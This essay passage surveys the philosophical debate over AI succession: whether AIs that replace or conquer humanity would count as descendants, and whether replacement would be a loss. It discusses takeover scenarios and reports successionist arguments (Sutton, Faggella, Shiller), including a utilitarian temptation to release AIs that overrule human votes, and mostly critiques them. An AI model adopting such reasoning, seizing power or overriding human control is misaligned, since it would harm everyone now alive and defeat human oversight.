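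The genetic link between ancestors and descendants weakens quickly too. A child inherits half of a parent's DNA, a grandchild a quarter on average, and a descendant ten generations away about one part in a thousand. Someone who thinks of distant descendants as continuing their own line is mostly thinking of people who inherit very little of their DNA.

But the rest of that distant descendant's DNA comes from other people who are alive now. Unless somebody redesigns them, our descendants will still start life as helpless babies, need sleep and die without water. These facts limit how strange a human society can become. Followers of a religion that forbade drinking water would die within about a week, whereas a machine could keep working with almost any belief about water.

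### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers Hanson in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), which reconstructs the dispute as a disagreement about what to expect from AIs. Those who worry about AI think that AIs are more likely than future humans to murder everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have goals that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both claims. If he is right, the only basis for fearing AIs more than future humans is that AIs are different from us.

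Carlsmith replies that some differences are good reasons for fear. It isn't bigotry, for example, to keep your children away from a neighbour who likes to murder people. He adds that the people Hanson criticises generally worry about what AIs would do, not about their being made of silicon, and would care about an AI that could be happy.

Hanson expects AIs to behave tolerably because companies will design them for human jobs, and because law and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that an AI trained to fit into the economy will have values like ours. Law is also a weak restraint on whoever holds most of the armed force, as AIs would on a planet they controlled.

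Nobody can compare the crime rates of two populations that don't exist yet, and humans' own record is poor. But whatever their character, human tyrants need air, crops and other people, so they would have no use for a planet on which no human could live, while a machine might do well there. This makes AIs a greater threat to human survival, even if they are no crueller than people on average. The difference in risk may be smaller for theft, since human conquerors have taken whole continents.

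Carlsmith also argues that if the third premise is right, and human values will drift until the future is worthless by our standards, this doesn't make the AIs any safer, but gives us reason to worry about future humans as well and to try to influence what they will value.

Hanson usually responds by asking whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. If we created beings who loved suffering, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He asks instead whether the Greeks themselves would have been glad after thinking it over. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then locking it in forever would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards. But Hanson denies that such reasoning explains much of the change in values since then.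 He seems to hold that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection, and that we should still accept a future that would horrify us in the same way.

Carlsmith thinks we can influence the future without brainwashing it. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants to turn everything into paperclips, and you push it instead towards a button that will create Bill, who keeps his promises. You haven't tampered with Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what future beings will care about, and credits Hanson with noticing a real problem.

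Elsewhere, Carlsmith sums up the rival picture by comparing AIs to a second advanced species, more powerful than ours, and remarks that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. One of his readers objects that this treats the AIs as a single side. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they united, but they never do, because they have little in common besides cleverness. AIs might likewise fight in mixed alliances with people. Another reader replies that unless many of those AIs are reliably on humanity's side, the result may look much the same to us, just as a country that two foreign armies fight over has still lost its independence.

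### Tests of descent and conquest

Much of this dispute comes from treating "descendant" and "conqueror" as opposites. Five things usually make somebody a descendant:

- Causal origin: the parent brought the child into existence.
- Copied information: the child carries the parent's genes, knowledge or habits.
- Shared values: the child cares about much of what the parent cares about.
- Upbringing: the parent looked after the child and taught it.
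- Recognition: the parent accepts the child as their own.

None of these is strictly necessary, since an abandoned baby is still a descendant. Somebody is a conqueror if they use or threaten force, act without the consent of the people they overcome, and take land or power from them. The table applies both lists to four cases.

| Test | Human child | Adopted child | AI trained on human writing that takes over | Similar AI given power by agreement |
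|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal origin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copied information | Genes and culture | Culture | Culture | Culture |
| Shared values | Usually many | Usually many | Perhaps a few | Perhaps many, but hard to check |
| Upbringing | Yes | Yes | Only if training counts | Only if training counts |
| Recognition | Usually | Yes | By some people | By many of those who agreed |
| Force | No | No | Yes, or a threat of it | No |
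| Lack of consent | No | No | Yes | Only for those who refused or weren't asked |
| Dispossession | No | No | Yes | People lose power, but most gave it up |

The AI that takes over has a stronger claim to be humanity's descendant than an adopted child has to be its parents' by causal origin, because humans made it, but a weaker claim by upbringing. Engineers correct a model's behaviour during training, much as parents correct a child's, but the model never depends on them for years or grows up beside them. It is also doubtful that people would recognise the AI as their descendant. Most Americans in the Blue Rose poll opposed legal rights for AI, and few people would deny such rights to their own children.

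The two AIs in the table could have the same origin and training data. They differ most in how they came to power. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit neatly in the second list, because people would be dispossessed without force and would have agreed to many of the steps.

Some people in history have met the tests for both descendant and conqueror. In 1658 the Mughal prince Aurangzeb fought his brothers for the throne and imprisoned his father, the emperor Shah Jahan, who remained a captive in Agra until he died. Aurangzeb was a conqueror, but he was also Shah Jahan's son by blood and upbringing. An invading alien fleet would be only a conqueror, most children are only descendants, and a stranger who buys the house next door is neither. Since all four combinations are possible, showing that AIs are descended from people doesn't show that they wouldn't conquer people.

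Torres quotes the news site Vox as saying that successionists, people who would accept AIs replacing humanity, see AI as "our rightful heir". But an heir normally waits for the owner to die or give the property away. In 1882 a sixteen-year-old New Yorker named Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, whose will left Elmer most of the estate and who might have been about to change it. Nobody disputed that Elmer was his grandson or that the will named him, but the state's highest court refused to let him inherit because he had murdered his grandfather.

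### What the Neanderthals left

A species can vanish and still have descendants. Neanderthals lived across Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. Their lineage split from that of modern humans 520,000 to 630,000 years ago, according to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026). The modern humans who spread out of Africa 60,000 to 40,000 years ago were therefore the Neanderthals' distant cousins. The two groups overlapped for several thousand years and occasionally had children together before the Neanderthals disappeared, by about 40,000 years ago.

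People outside sub-Saharan Africa get about 2 per cent of their DNA, or around 60 million letters, from Neanderthals, with a range of 1 to 4 per cent. Different people carry different pieces. *Refining models of archaic admixture in Eurasia with ArchaicSeeker 2.0* found that together, the Neanderthal-like pieces cover about 440 million letters of the genome in Europeans (roughly 15 per cent) and 543 million in South Asians (roughly 18 per cent).

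Most people would say that the Neanderthals died out and left something behind, even though far more Neanderthal DNA exists now than when they were alive. If about seven billion people each carry 2 per cent, the total equals the DNA of 140 million Neanderthals. Anyone who judged success strictly by the number of copies would have to call the Neanderthals' disappearance a triumph. If machines kept human music and law but no humans remained, the most natural description would likewise be that humanity had died out and left something behind.

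The history of that DNA suggests what might happen to a cultural inheritance. Tsoupas and colleagues report that the Neanderthal share may have been 6 to 10 per cent just after the two groups mixed. Natural selection then removed many slightly harmful variants within 10 to 20 generations, and the share has been fairly stable since. Machines might likewise start with their largest share of human traits, quickly lose any that slowed them down, and keep the harmless ones for a very long time. For example, they could keep a taste for human music long after losing a reluctance to evict people. The comparison is limited because machines, unlike natural selection, could decide to keep a trait that put them at a disadvantage.

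Newcomers can dilute an inheritance as well. The same team found that 102 ancient European hunter-gatherers had 2.42 per cent Neanderthal ancestry on average, while 613 early farmers had 2.08 per cent. Based on simulations, the team attributes the drop mainly to the arrival of Near Eastern farmers, who already had less Neanderthal ancestry. Something similar could happen to AIs if companies trained each new generation on more machine writing and less human writing.

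It is much harder to tell from genes whether the Neanderthals were conquered. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* describes ten genomes of Neanderthals who lived between 49,800 and 40,000 years ago, when modern humans were already in Europe. None showed recent modern human ancestry, even though one of the ten came from a layer that also contained a modern human bone. Ten genomes are a small sample, but they suggest that the mixed children whose DNA survives grew up mostly among modern humans. Their Neanderthal parents might have joined those groups willingly or been taken captive, and either history could leave the same 2 per cent of Neanderthal DNA in many people today.

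The answer also depends on the individual Neanderthal. A woman who had a child with a modern human had a literal descendant. Most of her relatives left no lasting line of descendants, and strangers ended up with all their land. Machine descent could be at least as uneven, since a few engineers might think of an AI as their child while everyone else saw it only as their replacement.

### Kinship by degrees

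If descent comes in degrees, it might be possible to measure. Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection favours AIs over people, has since proposed a way to do so. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, starts from Parfit's view that what matters in survival is a matter of degree, and extends it from a person's future selves to other people and to AIs. On this view, what you have reason to care about is

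*S* = Σ *c w*

where *w* is how well some being's life is going, *c* is how much of your own identity that being carries, and the sum includes every being that can fare well or badly. Someone who set *c* at 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else would be completely selfish. Someone who gave everybody the same *c* would be completely impartial. Hendrycks thinks the right setting lies between the two.

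He treats an identity as a set of pieces of information and divides the credit for each piece among everyone who carries it. Suppose yours consists of 100 equal pieces. Sixty exist only in your head, ten are memories you share only with your husband, and thirty are common knowledge. You get 60 for the private pieces and 5 for your half of the shared memories, so your *c* for yourself is about 0.65. Your husband's is about 0.05. The thirty common pieces are split among eight billion people, so a stranger's *c* is almost zero.

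If machines trained on public writing replaced everyone, they would hold the thirty common pieces and none of the others, so together they would carry 30 per cent of you. That total would be the same for a thousand machines or a trillion, because more copies only divide the same credit further. An AI that had been your close companion for decades would also carry some of the other seventy pieces. This account of partial survival is more plausible than Hanson's, under which anything that picks up our habits is simply a descendant.

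Hendrycks gives illustrative figures for a typical person, based partly on guesses about how people spend their time. The person's *c* is 0.577 for themselves, 0.093 for a spouse, 0.085 for an only child, 0.070 for a close companion AI (if the AI is sentient) and 0.026 for each parent. If these figures are anywhere near right, people care more than three times as much about an only child as about a parent. Moravec and Hanson cast humanity as the parent, a metaphor that gives people a reason to be generous to the machines but a much weaker reason to expect generosity back.

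To strengthen the machines' side of the bond, Hendrycks proposes "identity engineering", in which AIs build up long private histories with particular people, so that losing those people would mean losing part of themselves. He calls people alive today "Generation Zero", the founders of a chain in which each generation of minds looks after the one before because it too will become obsolete. That gives later machines a reason to protect earlier machines, but less clearly a reason to protect humans, since machines could easily make a rule that covered only their own kind, as they could with property.

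The companion bond has a similar gap, because it protects only people who have companions, and only if the AIs think of themselves in the way Hendrycks recommends. He warns that a single model serving hundreds of millions of users would have almost no connection to any one of them.

The formula also counts what a being knows about you, however it feels towards you. A blackmailer who has copied your private letters has information in common with you that nobody else has, and so gets a high *c*. Hendrycks leaves open whether all information should count or only psychological contents. The narrower version might exclude the blackmailer's files, though perhaps not his memory of reading them. Under the broader version, a machine that had read everybody's private messages before it seized power would be a close relative of each of its victims, even though each victim, as one of eight billion, would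 be almost nothing to it.

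## Would replacement by better minds be a loss?

People who agree that machines would end the human species can still disagree about whether that would be bad. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AIs to replace humanity. According to a Vox definition that Torres quotes, some successionists think it is wrong even to align AIs with human values, because the AIs might become morally better than people. By autumn 2026, Dan Hendrycks and the statistician Olle Häggström had written essays in response to the view, and Häggström's was about people who welcome the end of the human race.

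### Inevitable, acceptable or required

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in July 2023. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports his view that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He thinks succession is inevitable, so people should prepare for it and not fear it. But death is also inevitable, and doctors are still right to resist it, because when and how people die matters. If resistance delayed succession by a thousand years, more than thirty generations would get to live.

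Sutton has also defended a weaker claim. Hendrycks quotes him in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) as saying that human extinction would be OK if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Someone could accept this and still oppose every AI that companies are likely to build.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, goes further and treats replacement as a duty if the successor is good enough. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future in their place. He thinks creating one should be the ultimate aim of advanced AI. Because he requires the successor to be conscious, he would count replacement by machines that aren't conscious as a disaster.

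Hendrycks sorts successionists by what they value. Accelerationists want more intelligence, complexity and energy use, and often appeal to natural selection. By that standard, a plague that wiped out humanity and thrived would also deserve to win. Utilitarians want more well-being, and some of them conclude that AIs could have far more of it than people. Hendrycks cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 5 per cent of AI professionals accept human extinction for accelerationist reasons and about 10 per cent accept it because they expect AIs to be morally superior. These are one person's impressions, but the AI researcher David Krueger also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity (testimony on openparliament.ca).

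### Musk's bootloader

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Elon Musk wrote in 2014 that he hoped humanity was not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, but thought it increasingly probable. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres records that the AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace people with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk still expressed concern about AI safety.

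Musk's comparison of humanity to a bootloader implies that humanity could succeed through what machines did later, whether or not anyone was alive to see it. He doesn't mention extinction, though, and a bootloader usually stays on the computer after it has finished its work.

Musk was more protective of people in a podcast released on 1 December. 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) reports that he declined to reduce humanity to a bootloader for digital superintelligence, which has yet to prove reliable. People have already proved themselves on Earth, so he sees them as a backup for civilisation. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) reports that he still sides with humanity, and that Larry Page, a founder of Google, once called him a "speciesist" for worrying about AI. Reliability is a weak reason to keep people, though, because it would no longer apply once the machines had proved reliable for long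 enough.

Ginevra Lily Davis is more enthusiastic about the bootloader idea in *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena. She imagines aliens arriving in 10,000 years to find only a superintelligence where humanity used to be, and asks whether human life would have had a meaning. She thinks people want such a meaning to be cosmic in scale, to matter in their daily lives, and to put them on the side of good. Explaining why people exist isn't enough, which she illustrates with an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If we learned that aliens had bred us for food, we would know our purpose but wouldn't find it satisfying.

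Davis argues that building superintelligence could meet her conditions. It would be cosmic because the machines could spread through the universe, and personal because companies train AI on nearly everything people have written, including Reddit threads. She admits that the machines' goodness is the most doubtful part, and calls creating them humanity's greatest act of trust and hope.

Her argument also relies on comparing humanity to a finch's beak, whose purpose is to crack nuts. Finches have such beaks because cracking nuts helped earlier finches survive. No early human survived because a distant descendant would build a computer, so superintelligence can't explain humanity's existence in the same way. Even if building it is the most important thing people ever do, that wouldn't make it the meaning of human life. Nobody would call ruining the climate the meaning of human life if that turned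 out to be people's most important act.

### Shiller's argument

The most careful case for replacement comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally important trait that natural minds have, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out ageing, cruelty, hopeless desires and other human failings, so the artificial minds will have much better lives.
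3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a fairly low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial minds would turn them into well-being more efficiently than people do.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, without anyone being forced.

Shiller concludes that people should engineer their own extinction so that artificial minds can have the resources. He calls this the good and decent thing to do but leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

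The third premise is the argument's main moral claim. Shiller supports it with the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for future generations. Climate policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so in a few generations it changes who exists. The people born into the ruined world can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because it leads to worse lives than the alternative. Shiller then asks why there should be a duty to avoid worse lives but none to choose better ones.

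He responds to several arguments for keeping humanity. One is that struggle and failure make a life better, but he replies that engineers could give artificial minds the ideal amount of both. Another is that medicine could perfect people instead of their being replaced, but he replies that they would still need farms and houses. A third is that humanity adds to the world's variety. He replies that artificial minds could be more varied still, and that a token number of people could live on in small communities.

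That last reply weakens Shiller's conclusion, because if a few small communities can stay, the argument supports giving most resources to artificial minds but no longer supports extinction. He also says that sceptics may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises.

### What the total view adds

Shiller doesn't commit to any theory of what people owe to the future, but some versions of his argument depend on the total view of welfare, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone in it. On this view, new happy lives can make up for lost ones.

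Suppose the next generation could be either eight billion people with a well-being of 50 each or eight billion machines with a well-being of 60 each. The machines have the higher total and the higher average, so someone who cares about either should prefer them. Now suppose the same resources would instead support 80 billion machines with a well-being of 40 each. Replacing the people would then raise total well-being from 400 billion to 3,200 billion but lower the average by a fifth, so only the total view would favour it. The efficiency Shiller mentions in his fourth premise therefore matters much more to someone who holds the total view than to someone who just wants future lives to go well.

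The total view can also justify killing people. If a machine killed eight billion people and created enough happy minds afterwards, the sum would be higher than before. Shiller's argument avoids this by requiring that replacement do little harm to people now alive, but a strict believer in the total view has no reason to add that condition.

In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks argues that this makes the total view dangerous. Philosophers have long discussed an imaginary "utility monster", which gets so much pleasure from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Conscious AIs could be real utility monsters. Hendrycks points out that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such minds by the kinder name "super-beneficiaries", and have described a compromise in which the super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and people get the other 0.01 per cent.

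Hendrycks dismisses the 0.01 per cent share left to humans as a terrarium, but it could be very large. If the resources were the Sun's entire output, that share would be about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. His better point is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. If people voted to keep AIs under their authority for ever, a utilitarian might think the vote wasted most of the future's potential and be tempted to release AIs that could overrule it, at some risk of extinction. On a strict total view, people shouldn't keep even the Earth if machines could get more well-being from the same sunlight, however many stars the machines already had.

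Hendrycks is less convincing about how close this danger is. He accepts that the utilitarians he names may not want extinction, and much of his evidence about their influence is that some of them have lived with or married one another. An unpopular conclusion also doesn't refute the theory behind it, since many slave owners would have been appalled by impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Hendrycks prefers his own theory, in which people care more about those who share more of their identity. That theory avoids the utility monster, but people could also use it to excuse favouring their own nationality or sex.

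### Which machines would be good successors?

In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Paul Christiano asked which AIs would make good successors to humanity. His best guess was that this was the most important question in moral philosophy at the time. By "unaligned" he meant an AI that isn't trying to do what people want. He thought a future run by AIs could be good because they wanted what people want, or because they flourished in their own way and people had reason to be happy for them.

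Christiano rejected the common feeling that people should be happy for their AI descendants no matter what those AIs choose to do. He thought this feeling came from comparing AIs to children, when comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. He saw no reason to celebrate a universe full of automated fast-food chains pursuing some strange equivalent of profit.

To show that some unaligned successors might be good, he described an admittedly implausible plan. People would simulate the Earth and wait for evolution to produce a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own. They would check whether its members were decent enough to offer a simulated civilisation the same chance. If so, people would reveal the real world to them and hand it over. The plan applies the golden rule to civilisations, since each treats another as it would hope to be treated in the other's position.

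Readers of the essay found two weaknesses in the plan. Predicting how an alien civilisation would use its power might be about as hard as aligning an AI. And anyone willing to hand over the universe probably expects the newcomers to share basic human values, so the newcomers would be more aligned than the label suggests. Even so, Christiano's question is more useful than asking whether machines in general deserve to inherit the Earth, because a decent civilisation and an automated burger chain could be equally intelligent.

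### Loyalty and continuity

The moral philosopher Bernard Williams thought people could reasonably side with humanity without first proving that it was best. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who study humanity, decide that its faults are incurable and conclude that the universe would be better without it. If some people agreed with the aliens and helped them, Williams thought the natural question to ask those people would be which side they were on.

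Page's word "speciesist" implies that this loyalty resembles racism. Williams argued that racists usually defend their preference with false claims about the people they despise, whereas "she's a human being" is a reason by itself. He also denied that humans need to matter to the universe in order to matter to one another. This is a good defence of people who resist replacement, but it doesn't show that replacement would make the world worse. The aliens might be loyal to their own kind too, so an impartial observer would need some other way to choose between the two.

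In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that people have a reason to care about humanity's future because the value they find in their own activities depends heavily on others living after them. He asks readers to suppose that they will live out their natural lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would be horrified, and many would lose interest in their work, even though their own lives would be no shorter. He gets a similar result by supposing that everyone becomes infertile and nobody dies early.

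Successors might fill part of this gap. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings could provide a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives and so make life today more meaningful. Whether they did would depend on which human projects the machines continued. A mathematician might be content for machines to finish her proof. A doctor seeking a cure for childhood leukaemia would have less reason to be satisfied, because there would be no children to treat.

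In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, which gives people a reason to ensure its survival but not a duty to create as many happy people as possible. Similarly, someone who loves a language has reason to keep it alive but needn't want everyone to speak it. On this view, replacement is a loss even if the last humans die contentedly and the machines are happier than people ever were.

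Frick's view does not settle how large the loss would be. Someone could accept replacement by sufficiently happy minds if they give the survival of a species limited value, but not if they think nothing could make up for its extinction.

### What if nobody is there?

Everything said so far about the machines' welfare assumes that they can feel. If they can't, as Caplan worried about emulated minds, billions of people who have experiences would be replaced by machines that have none. Shiller assumes that artificial minds could be conscious, but concedes that it is very reasonable to doubt whether anyone could ever know if they were.

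Asking the machines whether they are conscious wouldn't settle the question, because a system trained on human writing could describe joy and grief convincingly without feeling either. Engineers could inspect its workings, but they would need a theory of consciousness to know what to look for. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious when it makes information widely available to its different parts, and a suitable program could do that. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure of causes and effects, which implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. The two theories could imply opposite conclusions about the same machine, and researchers have no agreed test for choosing between them.

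Having strange goals doesn't mean a machine lacks feelings. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that the impression that misaligned machines are especially likely to lack them often comes from picturing a single-minded maker of paperclips. But a conscious ruler might still do little good. Christiano argued that what an AI wants matters much more than what it experiences, because its wishes determine what it fills the universe with. For example, one happy machine that covered a galaxy with unfeeling factories would add very little happiness.

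A small calculation shows how much depends on the chance that the successors are conscious. Suppose the next generation could be eight billion people with a well-being of 50 each, or 80 billion machines that would have a well-being of 60 each if they were conscious. If they aren't, their world is worth nothing. Let *p* be the probability that they are conscious. On the total view, in billions, replacement is better when

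4,800*p* > 400

that is, when *p* is above about 8 per cent. The table shows how the threshold changes with the moral theory.

| What matters | Chance of consciousness needed to favour replacement |
|---|---|
| Total well-being | More than 8% |
| Total well-being, plus human survival valued as highly as the people's well-being | More than 17% |
| Average well-being | More than 83% |
| Total well-being, plus human survival valued at eleven times the people's well-being | No chance is high enough |
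| Only the well-being of those who will exist whichever choice people make | No chance is high enough |

Someone who gave the machines a 30 per cent chance of being conscious would therefore favour replacement on the total view but reject it on the average view. Shiller calls the way out in the last row extreme because it would also permit ruining the climate for people who don't yet exist.

The machines might also be conscious and miserable. If there were a 20 per cent chance that conscious machines would have lives as bad as the others were good, each one's expected well-being would fall from 60 to 36, and the threshold on the total view would rise from 8 per cent to 14. With a 50 per cent chance of misery, replacement would never be worthwhile.

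Even someone who accepts the total view has a strong reason not to replace humanity this century. Toby Ord estimates that each year of delay puts one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach. If successors could fill the rest, and research could raise the chance that they would be conscious from 50 to 51 per cent, the improvement would be worth a delay of nearly 100 million years. This assumes that humanity survives during the research, so a serious risk of extinction would justify moving sooner.

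### Killing, consent and childlessness

How replacement happened would also matter, even if the resulting world were the same. A machine that killed everyone would take decades of life from most of its victims, and would wrong them whether or not happier minds followed. Only a theory that values people solely for their well-being, and gives them no rights, could find this acceptable. Shiller explicitly refuses to justify replacement by force against the wishes of people now alive.

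Replacement by consent avoids that wrong, but everyone would have to agree, because a majority can't consent to death on behalf of a dissenting minority the way it can set their tax rate. People could more plausibly agree to stop having children, and then nobody would die early. Shiller imagines each human generation being much smaller than the last, or a single generation raising artificial offspring instead of biological ones. He thinks the last humans needn't be lonely, since they would have one another and the machines for company.

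Stopping births is much gentler than killing, but it still denies children to people who want them. It would also be hard to justify to the few born near the end. A girl born among the last thousand humans might have few human friends and no partner because of a choice her great-grandparents made.

Shiller accepts that people may have a right to decide whether to have natural children. If they do, his plan could probably never be completed without force, since a single community that kept having enough children could keep the species going.
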